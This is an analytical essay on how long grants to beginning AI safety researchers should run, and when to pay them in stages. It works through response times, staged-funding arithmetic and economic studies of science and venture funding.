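| Coefficient Giving's target for career grants: 6 weeks | 1.6 months | 4.6 months | 10.6 months |
| LTFF mean, to 2023: 54 days | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | 10.2 months |
| Astralis Foundation's target for a final decision: 8 weeks | 1.2 months | 4.2 months | 10.2 months |
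| Lightcone Commons, after just missing a round: about 3 months | At once | 3.0 months | 9.0 months |

The last row is a worst case for Lightcone Commons, the platform that took over most of the LTFF's open applications. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the outgoing managers imported almost all the applications that applicants had agreed to share. An applicant who just misses one of the three-monthly rounds may have to wait for the next, and then for the evaluators to read the proposal. But Lightcone Commons lets people update an application after submitting it, so a grantee could apply early and add results as they come in. This would fix much of the problem if evaluators look at the updates.

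The Transformative AI Fund launched on 11 August 2026, according to its forum page, *Transformative AI Fund*, and has not yet committed to a response time. Its staff have said that replies will be slower at first and that they won't promise a number until they can keep to it. They treat speed as a priority because people who can't get funding in time may take a safe job or start a PhD instead.

These waits are short for charitable grants. Lightcone Commons puts the average at more than six months, though it is advertising a faster alternative, so its figure may be too high. At that speed, someone with a six-month grant would have to reapply before starting work. A person with long experience of non-profit fundraising guessed that a two-month reply is faster than about 80% of foundations manage. If that is right, the LTFF was fairly quick, and its three-month grants were too short for any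 normal funder's reply time.

The calculations also assume that the funder approves the renewal and pays as soon as it decides. The fund had approved Turner's $220,000, for example, but had not yet paid it when the managers wrote their 2023 report. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF accepted about 19% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024, down from 37% in the previous period. Returning grantees with results to show presumably did better, but they could hardly count on approval. Someone who wants two months to look for a job after a refusal has to reapply 2.2 months into a six-month grant. On a three-month grant, they would have to reapply before the grant began, unless the funder had already agreed to a second tranche.

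### Richard Möhn's nine months

Richard Möhn, a software developer in Kagoshima, Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes what happened when his funding ran out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had paid him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, or about $45,000 in total, which is close to the LTFF's average grant. That money had to cover his social insurance, time off to do his accounts, and savings for periods without income.

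He used the first stretch of funding to finish a program based on one of Christiano's ideas. From June 2019 he read up on the field, wrote down 23 possible projects and chose one. He then studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, adapted some existing code and ran experiments. After Christiano's money ended, he applied to the LTFF and to the EA Foundation Fund, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams do research, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find money to live on from March to May. That March he announced he was leaving.

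Möhn blames himself more than the funders. He writes that his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he knew too few researchers who could have vouched for him to the funds. He lived far from where most of them worked and had missed the best conferences and summer schools. He also wasted time, and only got this under control at the start of 2020, when it was too late.

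In notes he added later, he said his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results from the beginning. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning, he would have had results to show in 2019. Still later, he wondered whether starting with projects had been fine and the real mistake was jumping between areas, which meant starting from scratch each time.

Nothing in Möhn's account suggests that more money alone would have stopped him changing direction. Another six months might have given him a finished set of experiments to show the two funds, since he spent much of the second stretch reading, choosing a project and studying. But he had already spent years on research, part of that time as a research student, and he writes that it always left him doubting whether what he did was useful, whereas with software he could see whether it worked. He thought more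 feedback would have helped, but that required people as well as time, and a longer grant would only have given him time.

This is one person's account of his own failure, and the funders may have had other reasons. He also did not leave for good. His LessWrong profile, which reproduces *I'm leaving AI alignment*, now points readers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations for examples of projects he helps sponsor through an organisation called Ashgro.

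### Should beginners get long stipends with few conditions?

Some people would like funders to pay promising young researchers for one to three years and ask for little in return. One advocate of exploratory research made the case by criticising the Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship. Applicants need a place on a PhD programme, an adviser who will support work on existential risk from AI, and a technical specification of their proposed research. Fellows then submit a report of about a page each year. The critic granted that these requirements were reasonable, but he thought the field most needs new approaches to the core of the alignment problem, and applicants can't write a technical specification for an approach they haven't found yet.

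He also doubted the advisers. He knew something about roughly a dozen professors on the list of academics linked to the fellowship, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student who was really exploring. He suspected that the rest had an incentive to say whatever brought in the funding. He proposed that funders tell students outright that journals, conferences and professors can't judge success at this kind of work. He hadn't surveyed the professors, and admitted that he could be wrong about them.

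Short grants make exploration harder still. A researcher who has to show progress after five weeks will sensibly choose a project that produces something by then, such as repeating a known experiment on a new model. Work that looks unproductive for eight months and then turns out to matter has no chance under such a schedule. This seems to favor me-too projects even when the funder would prefer riskier work.

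One grantmaker on Manifund said that even with much more money, he wasn't sure that stipends of one to three years with no questions asked would be the right choice for talented beginners. Recipients might lack a mentor, a way to find out whether their ideas were any good, support when they got stuck and access to the most capable AI models. PhD programmes provide at least some of this. Supervisors have a reason to want their students to succeed, because universities judge them partly by their students, and the pressure to publish makes students explain and defend their work.

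LTFF managers made a similar point about their own grants. One recommended $50,000 for six months of independent research but encouraged the applicant to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done there. He saw the grant as a good second choice, since the jobs were very competitive. The fund did give some beginners longer stipends, including $30,000 for 18 months of independent study and research, or about $1,700 a month. It gave Vanessa Kosoy, who already had a research programme and a track record, $100,000 over two years. This covered half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half.

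Critics of long unconditional stipends seem right that freedom is most useful to researchers who can already tell a promising idea from a dead end, and that most beginners can't do that without help. But this is a reason to give beginners a mentor, which a three-month grant doesn't provide either. A year's stipend, plus a conversation with an experienced researcher every week or two, would meet most of the objections on both sides. At the rate for continuing a MATS project, the stipend would cost $96,000, before paying the mentor. That is about two and a half times the LTFF's average grant, so a fund with the same budget could support fewer than half as many people.

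## When is it better to pay in stages?

A funder who pays a beginner for six months gets six months of research and also learns something about how good the beginner is. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question-and-answer session hosted by Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers thought this information was often worth more than the research for marginal grants, the ones a fund would only just approve in normal times. For many recipients of these grants, the manager wrote, the main expected benefit was the chance that the researcher "winds up being surprisingly good at alignment research".

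The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes a typical applicant of this kind. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant shows interest and above-average competence, but nothing exceptional.

The manager also roughly guessed how much more valuable than expected a researcher could turn out to be. A marginal alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year, and at a 10% discount rate, paying for one indefinitely is equivalent to giving about $1 million today. The manager thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much as the marginal researcher, and a few a hundred times. But one short grant captures little of that extra value unless somebody keeps paying the people who turn out well, and it helps to stop paying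 the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that one applicant in five is strong, and that nobody can tell which one from the application. A strong researcher produces work worth $150,000 every half-year, while the others produce nothing of value. Each half-year costs the funder $40,000. (All these figures are invented. The $150,000 is what the funder thinks the research is worth.)

A full year paid up front costs $80,000. A one-in-five chance of $300,000 is worth $60,000, so the grant loses $20,000 on average. Paying for six months and then stopping, regardless of the results, loses $10,000.

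Now suppose the funder pays for six months, reviews the work, and pays for another six only if the researcher passes. The reviewers pass 80% of strong researchers and 20% of weak ones. Of every 100 grantees, 20 are strong and 80 are weak, so 16 from each group pass. Their 32 second grants cost $1.28 million and produce research worth $2.4 million, a gain of $1.12 million, or $11,200 for each of the original 100 grantees. Subtracting the $10,000 loss on the first six months leaves a net gain of $1,200 per original grantee.

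Being able to stop funding after the first stipend improves the result by $21,200 per grantee compared with paying for the year up front. The funder saves $27,200 per grantee by not paying a second stipend to 68 people, but loses $6,000 per grantee in work from four strong researchers whom the reviewers wrongly failed.

This depends heavily on how well the reviewers can tell strong researchers from the rest. If they pass 60% of the strong researchers and 30% of the others, 12 strong people and 24 weak ones continue. The second half-year then gains only $3,600 per original grantee, and the staged grant is worth −$6,400. A funder who judges only by the finished paper could easily select this poorly, because AI agents can now write competent-looking papers.

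Reapplying also takes time. If it takes one month of the first six, each strong researcher loses a sixth of their output for that period, or $25,000. Since one grantee in five is strong, the average loss is $5,000 per grantee, and even with the better reviewers the staged grant falls from +$1,200 to −$3,800. Counting the reviewers' time would lower it further.

| Arrangement | One in five is strong | One in two is strong |
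|---|---|---|
| Full year up front | −$20,000 | +$70,000 |
| Six months only | −$10,000 | +$35,000 |
| Review passes 80% of strong, 20% of others | +$1,200 | +$75,000 |
| Review passes 60% of strong, 30% of others | −$6,400 | +$62,000 |
| 80% and 20%, but reapplying takes a month | −$3,800 | +$62,500 |

The last column shows the same calculation for a more promising group, such as people with strong references from a mentored programme. For them, paying for the whole year is better than every form of staging except an accurate review that takes no one any time. Staging is most useful when the funder knows little about the applicants and most of them will probably be weak.

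### What further renewals add

The gain of $1,200 is small because the second half-year has to make up for all the first grants that produced nothing. It grows quickly if people who pass can be funded for longer. With the accurate review and no cost of reapplying, each further half-year adds $11,200, so the gain is $12,400 if a pass leads to another full year of funding. The less accurate review is worth having only if a pass leads to at least 18 more months of funding, and at 18 months the gain is $800.

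In general, let *p* be the share of strong applicants, *V* the value of a strong researcher's half-year and *C* its cost. The reviewers pass a share *a* of the strong and *b* of the rest, and everyone who passes gets *n* more half-years. The value per original grantee is then

(*pV* − *C*) + *n* × [*paV* − (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)*C*].

The first bracket is the funder's one-time cost of finding out, and the second is the gain from each half-year afterwards.

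More reviews help only up to a point. Over two years, a single review at six months gives +$23,600. Adding a second at 12 months, equally accurate and with independent mistakes, raises this to +$26,800, but a third at 18 months lowers it to about +$25,000. By then four in five of the remaining researchers are strong, so wrongly failing some of the strong ones costs more than failing the weak ones saves in stipends. Assuming independent mistakes also probably overstates the value of later reviews, since a manager who misjudged somebody at six months may well do so again at 12. It therefore seems sensible to review a newcomer early and leave longer gaps once they have passed.

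A staged grant with a positive net value may still not be worth making. The accurate staged grant costs $52,800 on average and produces $54,000 of research, or about $1.02 for each dollar, so a fund with better uses for its money would turn it down.

The LTFF counted a weak first grant against people. Its 2023 account of marginal grants includes a fictional but representative applicant, a computer science PhD whom the fund had already paid to learn machine-learning safety, "without substantial results". The applicant wants $85,000 to spend a year on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. The managers placed the request below their bar at the time, and would probably have funded it only if they had raised about $7.5 million over six months, well above their $5 million target.

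### Reviews can push people towards safe projects

Researchers probably do different work when a review is coming, but the example assumes they don't. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a person who can repeat a familiar method with known odds (exploitation), try a new one with unknown odds (exploration), or shirk. The model has two periods, and each ends in success or failure.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, so using it twice yields one success on average. A new method has a 40% chance of working the first time. If it works, the chance that it works again is 75%, and if it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes is 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.5), which is also one. (These numbers are invented too, but the calculation follows Manso's formula.) So the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success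 is above 40%, even if it is less likely to work at first than the familiar one. If the researcher had more than two attempts, a method with an even lower initial chance would be worth trying, because the researcher could use a discovery for longer.

Suppose the funder can see results but not which method the researcher chose. If the funder rewards success in the first period, the researcher does better to pick the familiar method, which succeeds 50% of the time instead of 40%. Manso finds that the cheapest contract for getting people to explore pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, but pays nothing for a success followed by a failure.

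If the new method is risky enough, the best contract may even pay for an early failure, because that failure is then a better sign that the person tried something new than two successes would be. But anybody can fail by doing nothing, so the contract must also reward later success.

Manso then looks at a funder who can promise only one period's pay at a time. If exploring takes much more effort than repeating the familiar method, no series of these contracts will get people to explore, because rewarding first-period success leads them to the familiar method and rewarding failure leads them to shirk. If the difference in effort is smaller, short contracts can work, but they cost the funder more than a long one. Three-month grants with uncertain renewal look a lot like these short contracts.

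The threat of losing funding discourages people from doing nothing, but it also makes a risky project less attractive. Manso finds that either effect can be stronger, depending on how much effort the new method requires of the researcher compared with the familiar one. Sometimes the funder does best by promising in advance to keep someone on after a failure, even though letting them go at that point would save money. Tenure is his example from academia.

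In the worked example, a little caution among strong researchers would cancel the $1,200 gain from staging. This would happen if the coming review led them to choose projects worth $6,000 less in the first half-year, which is only 4% of their output.

Telling people that failure is allowed may not be enough to change this. Manso retells the case of Bank of America, which set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the bank, which wouldn't accept them if they failed too often. An independent researcher with three months of money left has much more reason to be cautious than a salaried bank employee.

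Funders can reduce the problem by reviewing what a researcher did as well as the results. Manso notes that if the funder has even a noisy signal of what the person did, the best contract bases pay partly on that signal, and more so as the signal gets clearer. A research log would give a grantmaker such a signal. A researcher who ran a good test of a risky idea and got a clear negative result should pass this kind of review, while one who spent the time reading without a plan should probably fail.

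Manso's model of research is very simple, with two periods and two possible outcomes in each. He says that if an early breakthrough were possible, the best contract might reward it. He cites early studies of companies and science funding that support parts of the theory, but they don't settle how long a beginner's first grant in AI safety should be. When the funder doesn't know an applicant, and the applicant is probably not strong, stopping early saves a lot, so a short first grant seems right if the funder judges how the person worked. Someone who has already passed one review is a much better candidate for the long funding Manso describes, which tolerates early failure.

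### How venture capitalists stage their money

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, most of which won't do very well. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997) cites estimates that at most 20% of them let investors cash out successfully. Investors usually pay in rounds and decide before each one whether to continue.

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-funded companies. Investors gathered information periodically and kept the option of dropping companies with little chance of going public. They checked on companies more often in industries with heavy research spending, few tangible assets, and high market value relative to book value. This makes sense because a failed company's half-tested ideas are harder to sell than its machines. By these measures,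 a lone researcher with a laptop is an extreme case and should need frequent checks.

Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors located further from a company used more rounds, with less time between them and less money in each. This is probably because it is harder for them to check on the company in person. If so, a funder who hears from a grantee's mentor every week needs formal stages less than one who knows the grantee only through a form.

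Bergemann and Hege show when an investor should stop funding a project. In their model, a good project has some chance of succeeding in each round and a bad one never succeeds, so each failed round makes it more likely that the project is bad. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being good, and a good one has a 20% chance of succeeding in each round. After one failed round, the chance that the project is good falls to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. After two it is 39%, after three 34% and after four 29%.

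If each round costs $60,000 and success is worth $1 million, the next round pays for itself as long as the project has at least a 30% chance of being good (0.3 × 0.2 × $1 million = $60,000). The investor should therefore pay for four rounds and then stop. Money already spent should not affect the decision. These numbers are invented to illustrate their rule.

The rule assumes that the entrepreneur spends the money on the project. If they secretly keep one round's money, the project can't succeed in that round, and the investor becomes more pessimistic about the idea. The entrepreneur knows the idea wasn't tested, so their own opinion of it stays the same. To keep them honest, the investor has to offer enough to make up for the money they could have taken and for the worse prospects after a real failure. Over a long project this can cost more than the project is worth, so the investor stops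 too early. The same could happen in research without dishonesty, if a researcher loses two months to illness or broken software and the funder takes the lack of results as evidence against the idea.

Bergemann and Hege also separate staging from short-term refinancing, in which the entrepreneur must raise money on the open market every period. They find that short-term refinancing is never the best arrangement. Towards the end of a project worth finishing, the expected return is too low to cover both the investment and the entrepreneur's share, so no new investor will fund it. An investor with a long-term contract can accept a loss then because they expected to earn more early on. Staging within such a contract is fine, and it is the best arrangement when news about the project arrives in several steps.

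When a grantee's second tranche depends on a review, the funder has already set the money aside, but a grantee who seeks a renewal through an open call has to compete with everyone else who applied that month.

Administrative work also limits how finely a funder can divide a grant. An LTFF manager recalled, without being sure of the figure, that the charity handling the fund's payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000 for this reason.

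### When the second payment never comes

A start-up can do everything its investors asked and still fail to raise the next round because the market has fallen. Economists call this financing risk. Splitting the money into more rounds increases this risk, since funding may be unavailable at any of them.

In 2023, whether an AI safety researcher's grant was renewed could depend on when they applied. LTFF managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by that August, when donations were short. A renewal request that scored 2.7 would have passed in June and failed in August for the same work. That summer, many people from MATS were applying to continue research they had begun there. The fund described these applications as better than usual and highly time-sensitive in an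 announcement that a reader quoted in the September discussion.

The shortage continued into the autumn. In November the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of the most promising applications it had recently turned down for lack of money. A year later, a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research was among the fictionalised versions of applications the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected.

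In the worked example, an 11% chance that the money for the second half-year is missing would erase the $1,200 gain from staging. The LTFF's higher bar would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. If the chance of missing money were that high, staging would lose about $1,900. This somewhat overstates the loss, because a higher bar should exclude weaker researchers first. But the researchers also bear the risk, and those with good job offers may not wait to learn whether the money will come.

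A funder can avoid most of this by reserving the second payment when it approves the first. In the example, it would reserve $40,000 per person and, at the six-month review, free an average of $27,200 of that to spend on somebody else. The LTFF's managers smoothed their spending over months but generally not over years, because they thought large foundations could invest idle money better and donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend. A six-month reserve would have fitted that policy, but in the summer of 2023 it would have meant turning away even more new applicants.

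### Where the comparison with start-ups breaks down

Manso points out that founders with venture funding, who own part of their company, typically earn nothing for early successes and get most of their pay if the company later goes public or is sold. This fits his theory that late success should be rewarded, and it makes a stressful series of funding rounds easier to accept. A researcher on a stipend has no such stake in an idea. If it proves important five years later, they may get a reputation and a better job, but the only reward the funder controls is the next stipend, which it has to decide on while the work is still at an early stage.

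Venture investors and grantmakers also have different incentives. A venture fund's partners keep a share of the profits but don't cover the losses. According to Manso, this gives them a reason to keep funding projects for longer than is efficient, which may help innovation. A part-time grantmaker has no such stake in a struggling grantee and has many other applications to read.

Start-up investors also get better information than research funders do. They can see whether customers buy the product, and another investor may offer a price for the shares. Theoretical alignment work has no such test, so the less accurate review in the example is more realistic for that work. An experiment with a clear prediction is easier to judge after six months.

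Venture capitalists are also known for giving founders detailed feedback, and in Manso's model exploration can't work without it. If the funder can judge the first attempt better than the researcher can, the researcher needs the funder's assessment to know whether to change course. In 2023 an LTFF manager wrote that the fund rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and gave only limited feedback to approved ones. A researcher denied renewal might never learn whether the problem was the idea, how they had tested it, or a lack of donations that month.

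## What does research on science funding show about short and long grants?

Manso's theory predicts that people try riskier ideas if their funder tolerates early failure and rewards late success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this on biomedical scientists in the United States, where two large funders work in nearly opposite ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, pays for particular projects, typically for three to five years, and rarely renews a grant if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, picks people and lets them choose what to work on. Most HHMI appointments in the study initially ran for five years, and a scientist who failed the review at the end got two more years of money while looking for another funder.

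### Do more time and freedom lead to better science?

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed grants from NIH and elsewhere. Dropping people who had no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

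In the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more flops than the prize winners they were compared with: they published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They also changed topics more, judging by the keywords on their papers. The extra flops are evidence that HHMI didn't simply pick the best scientists, who should have had fewer flops than the prize winners.

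The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was about as forgiving in practice as it claimed to be. It did not renew 15.5% of the scientists at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. The scientists' publications predicted who passed the second review, but not who passed the first.

The study can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of everything else HHMI provided. HHMI's scientists also had generous budgets and received detailed criticism from eminent colleagues. Per dollar, they published no more than scientists on NIH grants. HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, so its committee may have picked people who were already about to do something bold. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the feedback might get worse if the programme grew.

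The most important result for anyone who funds short grants is how long the difference took to appear. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who checked after one year, or even three, would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

Short grants don't stop everyone from taking risks. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway and had good evidence that it worked within four years. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Capecchi called it a big gamble, since his funding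 would have ended abruptly if the data had come too late. We are less likely to hear from researchers who took the same gamble and lost.

### Which researchers take more risk when a grant is longer?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its other features. They emailed about 132,000 professors at about 150 large American universities and got usable answers from 4,175. Each professor read about a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with both figures drawn at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five, which included riskier projects, faster work and more accurate work.

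On average, longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking, but the effect differed between professors with tenure (a permanent post) and those without. The estimates imply that doubling a grant's length raises the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among the others. Longer grants made both groups care less about speed. Doubling the length cut the share who wanted to work faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%.

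Myers and Tham suggest that a slightly longer grant doesn't change when untenured professors must pass their university's tenure review. Tenured professors can also risk their reputations more safely. This fits the HHMI results, because HHMI's scientists already had tenure or were close to it.

A realistic change, such as making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger, shifted the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their current projects and perhaps less likely to start new ones, although the evidence for the second effect was weak after correcting for the number of tests. Neither length nor size changed how many chose to make their work more accurate. Myers and Tham infer that researchers neglect accuracy because nobody rewards it, not because they lack money.

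In another question, the professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and said how much money would make the two equally attractive. They would give up only about $57,000 of a roughly $780,000 grant, or 7%, to have one more year to spend the rest. This preference for money over time may not apply to independent researchers. Most professors get a salary whether or not they have a grant, so the extra year only gives them longer to spend research money. If an independent researcher's $48,000 has to last a year instead of six months, their pay falls from $8,000 a month to $4,000.

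Only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed finished the survey. Myers and Tham found that the respondents had grants and publications similar to those of people who didn't answer. They also varied the reminders and incentives at random to correct for differences they couldn't observe. They couldn't check whether professors with a real grant would do what they said they would.

### Small first awards and large second ones

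The best evidence on small grants to unproven applicants concerns companies. The US Department of Energy funds small firms in two phases. Phase 1 provides $150,000 for early testing and Phase 2 provides $1 million for later demonstration, according to slides the economist Sabrina Howell prepared for the National Academies. A firm could apply for Phase 2 a year after winning Phase 1. The department took no shares in the firms and didn't monitor them.

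Howell's report for the Department of Energy (2019) covers competitions between 1995 and 2013 in two programmes, one for renewable energy and efficiency and one for fossil fuels. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and gave grants to those above a cut-off. Firms just above the cut-off should be much like firms just below it, so if they later perform differently, the grant is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

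*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) reports that Phase 1 awards raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue, and stronger effects for firms that were short of cash. Howell thinks it unlikely that the award helped mainly by showing investors that the government had approved of the firm, so the work the money paid for is the likelier explanation.

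Phase 2 awards did much less. Howell's own summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports no measurable effect except a small gain in patents, weighted by how often other patents cite them. Nearly 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and she found signs of adverse selection, with the stronger firms tending to stay away. The department could make six or seven Phase 1 awards for the price of one Phase 2 award. If each raises the chance of venture capital by 9 percentage points, together they produce about 0.6 more venture-backed firms per million dollars. (This assumes that the extra firms would be like those near the cut-off.)

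The Phase 2 result is a problem for staged funding, which makes sense only if the people worth funding again apply for renewal. In AI safety, the researchers who do best on a first stipend may take a job at an AI company or a research institute and never apply. Their first grants may still have been a great success, but the renewal applicants would then be weaker than the first-round results suggest.

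Howell studied one department, and the results may not hold elsewhere. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) concludes that these programmes work, but work differently at different agencies. It was written by people who took part in the National Academies' reviews of the programmes at five agencies.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses the same method to compare young scientists who just won a grant with those who just missed one. It studies the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands, which offers recent PhDs up to €250,000. The "Matthew effect" is the idea that success brings more success, regardless of merit.

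Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. The winners were also more likely to have become full professors 10 to 16 years later. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had made them publish more or get more citations.

Part of the gap came from losers who stopped applying. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for the next grant up and 26% won it, compared with 40% and 10% of the narrow losers. Among those who applied, 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing nearly a third of the gap. This is probably an upper limit, since those who didn't apply may have had weaker proposals. Most of the losers who didn't apply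 hadn't left academia or moved abroad.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH's standard research grant with 623 who narrowly missed it, all of whom applied between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among those who kept applying for or receiving NIH money, both groups published about the same number of papers in the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. They suggest that missing the grant made the losers stronger researchers.

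By the regression discontinuity estimate, a narrow loss also raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Suppose all of 100 winners stay but only 87 of 100 losers do, and each person who stays publishes 10 papers. At the hit rates above, the winners produce 133 hits and the losers 140. The losers' lead falls from 21% to about 5%, and would shrink further if some winners left too and the gap in departures stayed the same.

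| Comparison | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant (Bol and colleagues) | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant (Bol and colleagues) | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later (Bol and colleagues) | 28% | 19% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5%, first five years, only people still active at NIH (Wang and colleagues) | 13.3% | 16.1% |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, losing made people less likely to compete again, and winning didn't lead to more papers. They differ on citations, where Wang and colleagues compared only the people who stayed. If losers mostly come back when their work is going well, those who do will look better than the winners even if they learned nothing from rejection.

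To correct for this problem, Wang and colleagues removed the winners with the weakest records until the same share of each group remained, and the losers still came out ahead. They also found that the remaining winners and losers had looked alike before the decision. But this correction doesn't always work. Suppose 20 of 100 winners reapply regardless of how their work has gone, while only the 10 most-cited of 100 losers do. Removing the 10 least-cited winners who reapplied leaves 10 from roughly the top half of all winners, but the losers are all from the top tenth of their group, so they still look better.

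Researchers have since repeated both comparisons on about 110,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and Canada. Near the cut-off, losers who reapplied had more citations than winners who reapplied. When the researchers included people who never reapplied, the two groups did equally well after the first decision. This points to selection as the main explanation, though the team couldn't follow individual papers and some results depended on the assumptions of its statistical model.

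The repeat study also found that winning gave a much smaller advantage than in the Netherlands. Near the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later got another grant from the same funder, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage came mainly from winners applying more often, and reviewers didn't clearly favour them. It was largest in Luxembourg, at 46% of winners against 14% of losers, which may be related to the funder encouraging people to apply again.

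A British study of medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), also found that an early grant led to more research income later but no other difference in academic output overall. Among women, however, those who won grants gained more citations and influence than those who didn't. A result for one subgroup is more likely to arise by chance, so this finding needs to be replicated.

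### Why did money help the firms more than the scientists?

Howell's firms did far better with a grant than without one, while the Dutch scientists published about as much either way. This is probably because young Dutch scientists who missed out usually stayed in academia and kept doing research, whereas a small firm with no cash may have had to drop its idea. Howell found larger effects when cash was short. Many of the unsuccessful applicants in Wang and colleagues' study must also have won another grant fairly soon, because over the first five years they received only about $290,000 less from NIH than the winners, far less than the value of the grant they had missed.

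This suggests that a grant makes the most difference when the work would stop without it. The HHMI scientists are an exception, since most would have continued doing research anyway. But they got years of generous funding, freedom and feedback, while the Dutch scientists won a single grant. Azoulay and colleagues also studied an exceptional group rather than people near a cut-off, so some of the difference they found may come from how HHMI chose its scientists.

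### When renewal comes late

Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied people whose jobs depended on somebody else's grant. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data, and compared staff in laboratories where NIH funding was interrupted for more than 30 days with staff in laboratories where it continued. Each laboratory in the main comparison had only one standard NIH research grant.

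An interruption in funding made people 40% (3 percentage points) more likely to no longer be working in the United States, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. Some of these people had probably moved abroad rather than become unemployed. Among those still working in the country, people whose funding had lapsed earned 20% less than their peers. Trainees and other staff below faculty level lost the most.

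The LTFF's median reply time is about 30 days, so a grantee who applied for renewal on the last day of a stipend had roughly an even chance of going at least that long without funding, before counting the time it took to pay. Unlike independent researchers, laboratory staff also have an employer who may be able to cover a gap from other money.

Cheng and colleagues didn't randomise the delays. If NIH tends to be late in renewing grants to weaker laboratories, some staff at those laboratories might have left even without a delay. Comparing the same kinds of staff before and after an interruption reduces this problem, but it can't rule out that a laboratory was already in decline.

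### What carries over to a beginner on a six-month stipend?

An applicant who will have to take an ordinary job if rejected is in much the same position as a firm that has run out of cash, so Howell's results are a better guide to a first stipend than the Dutch ones. They support making many small first awards. But $150,000 is about four times the LTFF's average grant, and the firms already had a technology to test, whereas someone still learning the field may have nothing like a prototype after six months.

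The studies are much less useful for deciding whether a first stipend should last six months or twelve. The shortest hypothetical grant that Myers and Tham described lasted two years, and HHMI's scientists took at least four to pull ahead, so a year is still short by those standards. HHMI's results are therefore weak evidence for giving a beginner a twelve-month stipend, especially because HHMI chose people who had already run their own laboratories and published a major success. The better argument for twelve months is that the researcher spends less time reapplying and faces fewer gaps in funding.

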